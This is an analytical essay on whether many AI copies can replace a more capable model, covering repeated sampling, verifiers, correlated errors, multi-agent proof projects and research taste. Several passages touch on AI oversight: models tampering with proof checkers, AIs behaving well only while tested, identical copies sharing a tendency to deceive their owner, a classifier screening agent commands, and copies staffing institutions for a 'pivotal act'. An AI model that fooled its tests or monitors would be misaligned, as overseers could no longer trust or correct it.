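Extra copies and faster thinking get ordinary work done sooner. They can also produce work that a single copy would hardly ever manage, if many copies attempt the same problem separately and a verifier, meaning any procedure that tells a correct answer from a wrong one, picks out a success. A proof checker or an experiment can serve as the verifier. Many attempts can substitute for greater ability in this way because a correct answer is equally useful however capable the mind that found it.

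If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If N independent attempts each have probability p of succeeding, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^N. When p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is 63% with 10,000 attempts and over 99% with 50,000. When p is 1 in a billion, a million attempts give only a 0.1% chance. But each copy can try more than once. A company with OpenAI's chips might run 11 million copies, which could make two billion attempts in six months at one a day each. They would then have an 86% chance of at least one success, or 0.2% if p were 1 in a trillion.

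A simple model in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) helps explain how chances get this small. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and an AI gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and needs 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. With 30 steps, the same AI succeeds about once in a billion attempts. A more capable AI that got each step right 90% of the time would solve the 30-step problem about once in 24 attempts.

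The copies could make up the difference if they could check each step before starting the next. They would then need about two attempts per step, or 60 in total. This arithmetic supports Bostrom's expectation that crowds would fail at problems with no intermediate steps that anyone could check separately.

### The best of a million draws

Many tasks have better and worse answers rather than right and wrong ones. If the quality of attempts at such a task follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand independent attempts is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical attempt. The best of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations better, and the best of a billion about 6.1.

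Most of the gain therefore comes from the early attempts. The best of 50 attempts already has about 90% of the advantage of the best of 100. Wang and colleagues' agents showed a similar pattern when they worked alone, so the bell curve is a reasonable guide at that scale.

But copies of one model were trained on the same text and have the same tendencies, so their attempts are similar. Extra attempts help only with the part of quality that varies between them. If the correlation between attempts is 0.9, the standard deviation of that part is √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.32, of the total, and the expected gain is about 0.32 of what independent attempts would give.

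| Attempts | Expected best if independent | Expected best if correlated by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

A million attempts with this correlation are no more useful than ten independent ones. The 0.9 is only an illustration, and the real figure surely depends on the task. Someone with a million similar copies might gain more from making them differ than from running a million more.

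### What repeated attempts have achieved

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues made this method well known with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They had language models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and counted the problems that at least one attempt solved. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Another model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, built on stronger models, fixed 43% with one attempt.

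Repeated attempts didn't always help. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, perhaps because they had seen too little code in training.

On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails drops exponentially as attempts accumulate. Across a whole set of problems, however, the average score often improves much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 10 chance on half of the problems and a 1 in 100,000 chance on the rest. A hundred attempts solve nearly all of the easier half, and the next 900 achieve almost nothing. Real sets contain problems of every difficulty in between, and if enough of them are extremely hard, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as:

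share unsolved ≈ constant × k^(−b)

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law for a perfect verifier. If b is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts. This makes average scores a poor guide for planners of a pivotal act, who need to know the chance of success on a few particular steps.

*MOOSE-Star* (2026) describes a similar pattern in generating scientific hypotheses. To succeed, a model had to find the right earlier ideas and combine them correctly in one attempt. For many hypotheses, the chance of doing both stayed close to zero even with as many attempts as were practical.

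Epoch AI's 2025 study used FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. The second run added 5.4 percentage points, but the last 16 runs together added only 1.5, and Epoch AI guessed that the total would never reach 50%. As a check, it had GPT-5 try ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each, and every attempt failed.

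That result is discouraging for an owner who can run only hundreds of attempts, but it is weak evidence about what millions would achieve. If GPT-5 had a 1 in 10,000 chance on each of those problems, 1,000 failures in a row would be the most likely outcome, yet a million attempts on each would almost certainly solve all ten. Some of the problems may also have had faulty answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In earlier work by Brown and colleagues, the one school-level problem that a model failed 10,000 times turned out to have the wrong answer in the key.

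A better model soon succeeded where repeated attempts had not. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. The 2025 test used different problems, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a few dozen attempts by an older model were a poor substitute for a new one. If intelligence has a low ceiling, waiting for a better model stops being an option, and making more attempts may be the only one left.

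When a proof checker can verify the results, models have so far kept solving more problems as spending increases. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 unproved conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which they had to prove or disprove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them at up to $50 each, and the best model settled 44% of a random subset at up to $200 each. Every tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points, with no clear plateau. However, the money paid for one agent to keep revising its proof, not for independent attempts. Most of the conjectures had also probably received little attention from mathematicians.

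The results were more uneven on harder problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, each important enough that settling it would merit a paper in a leading journal. GPT-6 Astra settled five of them at least once. It succeeded in all six attempts on one, all four on another, two of four on a third, and one of three on each of the other two. On 56 others, all 172 of its attempts failed. The attempts cost over $220,000 altogether.

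Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation would predict roughly this pattern, in which the model can solve some problems nearly every time but has only a tiny chance on many others. But two to five failures don't show that the model can't solve a problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the same conjectures, the number solved had reached 17 by 29 October, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI.

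### Choosing without a reliable verifier

Making many attempts helps only if someone can identify a correct answer among them. Brown and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems that had no automatic checker. As attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried selecting an answer by taking the most common one or by using a reward model (an AI trained to score answers). With the best of these methods, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

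Voting is especially bad at finding brilliant answers because they are rare. If only one copy in 10,000 has the right idea, the others will outvote it.

Human experts can check answers, but slowly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI worked through 700 open Erdős conjectures in ordinary mathematical language. Experts graded 200 candidate solutions and found 6.5% "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026), so they read 187 unsuccessful solutions to find 13 good ones. With a million candidates, the shortage of expert readers would become the main limit.

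If a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, making more attempts doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is right, and the verifier accepts every right plan but also one wrong plan in 1,000. Only about 9% of the plans it accepts are right, however many attempts the copies make. To be useful, a verifier has to accept wrong plans less often than the copies produce right ones. If the copies succeed once in a billion attempts, and the verifier accepts one wrong plan in a million, only about one accepted plan in 1,000 is right.

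Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect in programming. They accepted any program that passed a short set of tests, then ran a longer hidden set to see which programs worked. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the short tests and fail the hidden ones. As a result, some weak models could not match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers also subtracted points for accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

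### Copies that make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes, so their attempts can't be treated as independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models and found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more similar errors. In one extreme case, two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

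*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If different models make such similar mistakes, copies of one model are likely to make even more similar ones.

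Trammell remarks that even if every copy were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Einstein made some of the founding discoveries of quantum physics but never accepted the role it gave to chance, which Bohr defended. A hundred copies of Einstein would presumably have shared his objection.

Some evidence suggests that copies of the same model can find different arguments. GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of one Erdős conjecture used three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of another also used three, but its two disproofs of a third conjecture were essentially the same.

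An operator can also assign attempts to different approaches in advance. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) proposes this because independent attempts may cluster around the same likely solutions. *OPE* (2026) does it by giving attempts different outlines to follow. On two sets of mathematics problems, this method solved nearly every problem at least once, while ordinary repetition levelled off well below that. But if the same model writes the outlines, they are limited to approaches it would generate.

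Trammell suggests that developers could go further by fine-tuning each AI on different material or letting each keep learning from its own work. The AIs would then no longer strictly be copies. This would still be possible under a low ceiling on intelligence, because it makes the AIs different without making any of them more intelligent.

Copies can also criticise each other's work. A fresh copy will probably notice a slip in arithmetic or a forgotten case, since it is unlikely to make the same slip. It is much less likely to notice a mistaken belief that all the copies share. Suppose each critic independently overlooks 10% of ordinary faults. Six critics together then overlook only one in a million of them. But if 1% of all faults are of a kind the model can't recognise, adding more copies as critics won't catch them.

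Adding critics from another company may not be enough either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers with high confidence, and warns against treating agreement between model families as evidence of correctness. The comparison covered only 46 questions, too few to show how common these shared errors are.

Critics are most useful when they produce something anyone can check, such as a test that a program fails or a counterexample to a claim. Brown and colleagues suggest translating ordinary mathematical arguments into Lean so that a proof checker can verify them. If the translation is accurate, it no longer matters whether the critic shares the author's blind spots.

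### Which kinds of work can be checked

The value of a million attempts depends mostly on the verifier, so it varies greatly between kinds of work. The table lists these roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Kind of work | Verifier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checker | The formal statement may differ from what people meant |
| Code with tests | Running the tests | A faulty program can pass |
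| Physical design | Simulation, then a prototype | Simulations are incomplete, and prototypes take time and materials |
| Strategy | War games and expert judgement | Real opponents may behave differently |
| Alignment | Experiments on AIs, and expert judgement | An AI may behave well only while people are testing it |

Even proof checkers must be used carefully, because each additional attempt is another chance to find a flaw in the checker. Adamczewski and Bloom ran their models on one isolated machine and the checker on another, so that a model couldn't tamper with the result. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to the number-sequence conjectures with a second checker, the total fell from 147 to 144, mainly because five formal statements had an unusual defect.

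A proof checker also can't be used to decide which theorem to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. Arbital's theorem-proving AI has the same problem.

In computer security, attackers can check their work more easily than defenders can. An attacker knows that a program works when it breaks into a test system, and can discard a million failed attempts with no harm done. A defender who finds no flaw in a million attempts still doesn't know that the system is safe. Formal proofs can sometimes establish that a program meets its specification, but the specification itself may be wrong.

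Physical designs take far less work to produce than to test. If copies produced a million designs for a device and a workshop could build only 100 prototypes, the copies would have to use a simulation to choose which 100 to build. Testing the prototypes would reveal any mistakes in those designs, but not whether the choice based on the simulation had excluded a better one.

### Plans that allow only one try

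Repetition helps least with a plan that allows only one attempt. A plan with a 10% chance of working has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Many pivotal acts would probably allow only one, because other people would notice a failed attempt.

The copies could still write a million plans and carry out only the best, but somebody would have to choose it by judgement. If the judge's errors vary as much as the plans' real quality, the highest-scoring plan out of a million will be about 3.4 standard deviations better than a typical plan, instead of 4.9 with a perfect judge. If the errors vary three times as much as the quality, the gain falls to about 1.5. If the judge occasionally makes a huge mistake, the top-ranked plan is quite likely to be one that the judge badly overrated.

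The cost of failure also matters. Stroebl and colleagues found that when accepting a wrong answer costs more than a right answer gains, the best number of attempts can be zero. In general, acting is worthwhile only if:

chance that the chosen plan works > cost of failure ÷ (cost of failure + benefit of success)

If failure would do eight times as much harm as success would do good, a plan needs a better than 89% chance of working to be worth trying. Writing more plans doesn't help if the owner's judge can't establish that one of them is that likely to work.

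An owner can rely less on judgement by testing parts of the plan in advance. Copies could try the software on a replica of the target network and build the equipment on a small scale, repeating each test until it works. Much of the plan then becomes work whose results can be checked well, which is where having many copies helps most. But the copies can't rehearse how governments and rival laboratories will react to the whole plan, and if they all misjudge that in the same way, producing more drafts won't reveal the mistake.

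## Coordinating large numbers of copies

Even when copies can check every part of a plan, someone has to divide it up, assign the parts and combine the results. Copies start with the same skills and can read one another's records immediately. Their owner can save a copy's state, which is everything in its memory at that moment, and later start as many copies from that state as the available chips can run.

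Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how an employer could get more work from emulations of people, whose output varies with tiredness, distraction and boredom. The employer could save an emulation's state at regular intervals, find the one in which it worked best, and start a fresh copy from that state for every short job, deleting the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer task, an emulation would first learn what the task required, and the employer would then save it again and use copies for the separate pieces.

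Copies of an AI model could skip preparation by starting from a saved state. For example, one copy could read a large body of code, and a hundred others could start from its state without reading the code themselves.

The employer could also teach a subject to thousands of copies in different ways, keep the copy that did best, and use it as the starting point for the next round. A low ceiling on intelligence would eventually stop this process from producing more intelligent copies, but further rounds could still produce better specialists.

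### Whether copies would share aims

Shulman expects groups of copies to cooperate much more closely than people do. He calls such a group a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. All copies of one saved state start with the same motives, so an employer could test some of them thoroughly, watch them in staged situations, inspect their software, and then know what to expect of the rest. Experience might change their values, so each copy would work for a short time and then be replaced by a new copy of the saved state.

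Some emulations might accept deletion because they care more about the cause than about their own survival, as some soldiers do. Others might not regard it as death. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Shulman expects competition to spread the practice, because workers who accept deletion get more done per chip and their employers can outbid everyone else for computers.

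The same method could keep a very large organisation uniform. Shulman imagines copies staffing a whole army, civil service and police force, with perhaps one copy for every other resident. They could stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, or make a dictatorship permanent. He also describes how two states that distrust each other could enforce a treaty. Each state contributes copies to a joint inspection team, which runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. Any member can raise the alarm, but messages must be short and public so that nobody can hide a code in them. The team regularly returns to its saved state and forgets what it has seen.

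Critch's pivotal process might require governments to inspect one another's computers without learning everything on them. Human inspectors can't forget a secret on request, so AI copies that could do this would remove one obstacle. They wouldn't help if a government refused inspection altogether.

Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about emulations since the 1990s, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agrees that creatures with the same values coordinate better, but perhaps not by much, and he thinks keeping their values the same takes a lot of resources. Successful species and organisations often enforce shared values within a body, a team or a firm, but manage this much less on larger scales. Creatures with identical values can still coordinate poorly. A mind's values may also be spread through much of it, so an owner may be unable to hold them fixed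 while the rest learns. As copies adapt to different work, their values may change too, and finding the changes could take a lot of work.

Replacing every copy with a fresh one avoids that problem but loses what the copies have learned. If one has become good at chip design and another at negotiation, there may be no easy way to merge them, and a single version trained for both jobs may do each worse than a specialist would. Hanson thinks ordinary contracts and property rights would give most of the benefits with fewer drawbacks. An emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life, including when it ends, before anyone makes the copy.

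The objection about merging is weaker for today's AI models, because a copy can write down much of what it learns on a job for other copies to read. The objection would become strong again if developers gave the copies different extra training, which Trammell suggests they could do to make the copies think differently.

Copies with identical parameters can still have different aims, because what a model tries to do depends partly on its instructions. A copy told to finish a component by Friday and a copy told to reject faulty components will sometimes work against each other. Some values cause conflict because everyone shares them. A commenter under Hanson's post noted that emulations who all put the individual first, or who were all psychopaths, would gain little from sharing those values. The value that helps is putting the group's orders above one's own wishes, and members who hold it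 can differ about everything else.

Using identical copies also concentrates the owner's risk. If one copy would deceive its owner in some situation, the others probably would too, and a test that missed the flaw in one copy would miss it in all of them.

Hanson's doubts are mostly about scale, however. He accepts that workers copied from one intensely trained emulation will find it a bit easier to coordinate, but denies that this would extend to a whole civilisation. A group carrying out a pivotal act might need to cooperate for only a few months or years, though copies that had to keep watch afterwards would need to stay loyal for much longer.

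### Keeping a team on one plan

Copies with the same aim can still coordinate poorly. In August 2026, Anthropic set dozens of copies of its model Claude to write a proof in Lean of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. The first attempts failed. The copies made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) reports that they also duplicated work.

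The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph linking each statement a proof needs to the statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and others could look up which were ready to work on. Each entry had a plain-language description, so agents could search for existing results instead of proving them again. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* points out that the fix was not a better model.

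Prove2Me also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which helps agents avoid waiting for each step in a long chain of dependent steps. Han Yangmei (2026) described in *China Science Daily* FormaTheoria, a system that turns old proofs into a form a computer can check. For one theorem, its network contained 30,298 statements and definitions, and the longest chain of dependencies was 458 items long. If every item took equally long and had to wait for those it depended on, no number of agents could finish more than about 66 times as fast as one. But Lean lets an agent use a statement that nobody has proved yet, so Anthropic's agents could prove later steps before earlier ones. When they proved the last open statement, on the eleventh evening, the rest of the proof was complete within seconds.

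A false statement wastes all the work that relies on it, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. No proof yet used the lemma, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run. Later that day, an agent rechecked another lemma it had approved, only because a second agent objected. It found that it had cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side and decided to post a correction. Both were slips that a fresh copy can catch, unlike misconceptions that all copies share.

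The agents were much less reliable at estimating how long things would take. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes. An agent estimated that another step would take days, although its proof needed a theorem that was itself estimated to take months. A manager who relies on estimates like these will often assign workers to the wrong tasks.

Teams also have to keep two agents from changing the same thing at once. FormaTheoria runs independent tasks in parallel and computes a result only once when several tasks need it. It makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This was 4.2 times as fast as running all the tasks one at a time, far below 66.

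*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents repeated the Fermat proof without Prove2Me. Each agent worked on its own branch of the code and asked to merge its changes into the main version, where an automatic grader checked them. One agent led the other 999. With a lead, the helpers don't all have to keep each other informed, which avoids most of the communication overhead in Brooks's rule. But a lead that heard from every helper once an hour would have less than four seconds for each, so the agents also claimed tasks and shared notes through a database.

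Hardware can become a limit before communication does. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart for lack of memory, disk space or processing power, so Anthropic gave each of the thousand agents its own virtual machine. A separate classifier (an AI that sorts acceptable actions from unacceptable ones) checked every command and file edit before it ran, which no human supervisor could do for a thousand workers at once.

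The thousand agents finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the original team, and used a third as many tokens. This doesn't measure what extra agents contribute, because the thousand ran a newer model and started with 60 statements outlining the proof and 47 lemmas from the first run. Together they generated only about three times as many tokens an hour as the dozens of agents on the original team, so many of them probably spent much of the time waiting.

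### Comparing one agent with several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) is a more controlled comparison. It covers six sets of tasks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations. Some used a single agent, and others used a team whose agents worked independently, under a central coordinator, through direct contact with each other, or with a mixture of coordinator and direct contact. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and amount of computing, so a team couldn't do better simply by using more computing.

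A team's results depended on whether its organisation suited the task, and the wrong organisation made them worse. More capable models raised average scores under all five arrangements.

Holding computing equal is the right way to test whether to divide a fixed budget among several agents. The test is stricter than necessary for an owner with idle chips, who can add computing with each extra copy.

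*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building software applications. The number of tokens each agent used fell until the team had about eight agents, then rose. But the team that uses the fewest tokens per agent may not build the best application. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found a decline in the results of much larger teams.

These numbers probably reflect the tasks and how the teams were organised more than AI agents in general. A formal proof breaks into thousands of statements that agents can check separately, while the parts of an application all have to work together. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests learning from the growth of firms, which has both economies and diseconomies of scale. An owner could follow this advice by measuring the benefit and cost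 of adding one more agent before starting a million.

### Three mathematical projects of 2026

The best-documented large teams of 2026 worked on mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm the finished result.

| Project | Agents and time | What people supplied | Checker | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | Dozens, 11 days | A published proof, Prove2Me, occasional priorities | Lean, throughout | Labour |
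| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom Math) | Dozens, 24 days | A published proof, a blueprint, direction and expert help | Lean, throughout | Labour, with some gaps in the proof |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | About 10,000, 88 hours | The choice of problem, prompts, and sharing of results between groups | Lean, after the search | Ideas |

Anthropic's staff wrote no mathematics for the Fermat project beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally named a topic to prioritize. But the agents had a finished human argument to follow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years writing a proof of the theorem in Lean, identifies it in *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it* (2026) as a 1995 account of Wiles's method. The agents also adapted 106 files from earlier human projects.

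The agents still had to write out every step that a human reader would skip, which took 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. They used six billion tokens. At Epoch AI's rate for human thought, that is equivalent to about 100 years of work, or ten years if the model needs ten tokens for each token of human thought. Not all of the work was routine. For example, when the agents got stuck using the usual approach to one step, one of them found an algebraic approach that worked.

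Axiom's project, a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, was larger and involved more people. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the blueprint that the agents received at the start, with 108 milestones, and names 31 human contributors.

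Most of this was labour too, but the published proof had faults. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where the new proof had to depart from it. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), the most serious arose because a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem relied on a false claim. The repair needed a new theorem, which Axiom proved with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, using a theory Solomon had published in 1976. A long plan for a pivotal act would probably contain faults as well, and there might be no expert with fifty years' experience of the subject to help repair them.

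OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of a project in which agents had no published proof to follow. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. They assigned groups of agents to all the open problems. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to disprove it. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

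Staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights and pass them between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

Work on this one problem used about 130 billion tokens, equivalent to between 200 and 2,000 years of human work by the same estimate. The agents sent 2.7 million messages. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs can't have exchanged a private message.

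This is the most impressive of the three results, but it doesn't show how much the number of copies mattered. The model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and staff switched to a further trained version partway through. OpenAI reports no comparison with 100 copies of the same model, or 10,000 copies of an older one, working on the same problem. Staff also did some of the work of a good research director, such as noticing that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising target.

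People also disagree about where the method came from. Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working on the problem together. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and then adopted their method, Scientific American reported. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this. He said OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but acknowledged that its full Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It recognises the pair's priority on a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

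If the method came from outside, someone else supplied the missing idea and the 10,000 agents carried it out. If it didn't, the agents found an idea that mathematicians had missed for about 90 years. Even on OpenAI's account, staff had heard a rumour suggesting that problems like this one were now within reach, which is useful to know before committing 10,000 agents. A team attempting a pivotal act would get no such hint, because nobody would have carried one out before.

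## How many ordinary minds one better mind is worth

An owner with more computing power can run more copies of the present model or train a better one. To compare these options, forecasters need to know how many ordinary researchers it takes to match one better researcher. If that number is always finite, a low ceiling on intelligence only increases the computing power needed for a pivotal act, because the owner can run enough copies to make up for the missing ability. But if some step needs an idea that no number of ordinary minds would have, running more copies won't be enough.

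### Converting ability into copies

Davidson and Houlden use an exchange rate of this sort in their model of AI improving itself. If a new training method makes an AI more able, and research speeds up as much as it would have with twice as many copies, they count the software as having doubled, even though the number of copies hasn't changed. They estimate that halving the computing needed for training is as useful as having four times as many copies, mostly because the developer can use the saving to train a more capable model. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a little over three times as many copies, and studies of human productivity suggested between five and six times as many.

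In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors explained the method with an example. Suppose that one standard deviation of ability is worth three times as many researchers, and that three times as many researchers make progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further standard deviation is worth the same again, then for n standard deviations:

equivalent number of researchers = 3^n

pace of progress = 1.5^n

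Six standard deviations are therefore worth 729 times as many researchers and about 11 times the pace. On a bell curve, roughly one person in a billion is that far above average, or about eight people alive today.

The figure of 729 depends heavily on how much adding researchers speeds up the work. If three times the staff gives 1.5 times the pace, that implies an exponent of 0.37 on staff size, which reflects both duplicated work and the shortage of chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden's median for this exponent is 0.3, within a range from 0.15 to 0.6. The table keeps the gain in pace at 1.5 times per standard deviation and changes only the exponent.

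| Exponent | Researchers worth one standard deviation | Researchers worth six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 15 | 11 million |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 3,300 |
| 0.37 | 3 | 729 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 58 |

Matching a better mind takes more copies when the exponent is low, because each extra copy then adds less. The highest figure happens to be about the number of human-speed copies that a company with OpenAI's chips might run.

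A survey of researchers at AI companies for the AI 2027 forecast implied that a laboratory staffed entirely by people as good as its best researcher would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. If progress scales with the number of researchers to the power of 0.3, the laboratory of median researchers would need about 450 times as many people to keep up. Davidson and Houlden likewise expect the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones.

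The method gives strange results in reverse. If each standard deviation of ability triples the number of average researchers a mind is worth, 11 million average researchers would equal a mind almost 15 standard deviations above average, far beyond any human who has ever lived. The author who gave the example doesn't believe this, and accepted that perhaps no number of average people could make as much progress as one super-genius. The method estimates what a small improvement in ability is worth and assumes that every later improvement is worth as much, without ever comparing average people and a super-genius directly.

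The author also called it extremely unrealistic to assume that real copies keep helping without limit. But most of the "copies" in the model stand for greater ability, which might keep helping, so the author hoped the two errors would roughly cancel. That may be good enough for forecasting how quickly AI improves, where copies are only a unit of measurement. But if AI ability has a low ceiling, the copies are real and there is no greater ability to offset the error. The 729 is an estimate of how useful a better mind would be, and we can't conclude from it that 729 ordinary minds could replace that mind.

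A reader of the paper doubted that data on ordinary researchers apply to better minds. The reader argued that someone who could memorise and understand the whole internet would connect facts that no one person had ever known together. Ideas that were nearly impossible for everyone else might look easy to that person, and we can't tell from past research how many such ideas remain. The author agreed that ability might be worth more above the human range than within it, and suggested comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best to look for signs of this.

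The example supports the case for human-level copies more than the reader intended. Today's models learn from much of the internet, so every copy has some of the advantage of having read everything, even if it reasons no better than a person.

### Research taste

Part of what separates the best researchers from the rest is research taste, or skill at choosing which questions and experiments to pursue. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, that separates taste from the labour of writing code. In simplified form:

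research effort = taste × rate of experiments

The median researcher has a taste of 1 and the top one in a thousand has a taste of 3.7, so the top researcher learns 3.7 times as much from the same experiments. Taste therefore rises by a factor of about 1.5 per standard deviation, as in the example from Davidson and Houlden's discussion.

Taste matters most when experiments are scarce. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a month. Once it has enough staff to keep the chips busy, another thousand programmers add little, whereas better taste makes each experiment more informative. In the model, extra programming can make up for some of the missing chips, but its developers are very unsure how much. Their 90% range for the speed of research with unlimited programming labour is 2 to about 200 times the normal pace. At 2 times, a laboratory with a taste of 1 could never match one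 with a taste of 3.7, however many programmers it added, but at 200 times it easily could.

The model uses the average taste of everyone in the laboratory. A commenter objected that the best people matter more than an average suggests, because they choose the direction for everyone else. If so, a better mind would be more valuable to a large team than to a small one. At an exponent of 0.3, doubling the pace by adding workers requires ten times as many workers. A director with twice the taste would therefore be worth nine million extra workers to a team of a million copies.

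Another commenter pointed out that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that their taste goes out of date as the field advances. If so, fast copies could improve their taste only as quickly as new results came in.

### Testing taste against human experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures taste separately from coding skill by splitting each research project between two agents. The agent under test, called the Researcher, proposes experiments and interprets the results but never writes code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100 and five days of real time.

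Jaffe and Sherburn also paid 24 human experts to act as the Researcher, at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model's score is the computing used in that attempt divided by the computing the model needs for the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved with 40. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

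These tests run only one experiment at a time, so better taste shortens the chain of experiments in a way that extra copies couldn't. But the score can't be converted into a number of copies. OpenAI's older model o1 scored 0.07 because the experts needed only about 7% of its computing time to match its final result. Giving o1 14 times as long might not have let it catch up, since older models often failed to get much beyond their first working solution and spent the rest of their time adjusting its settings.

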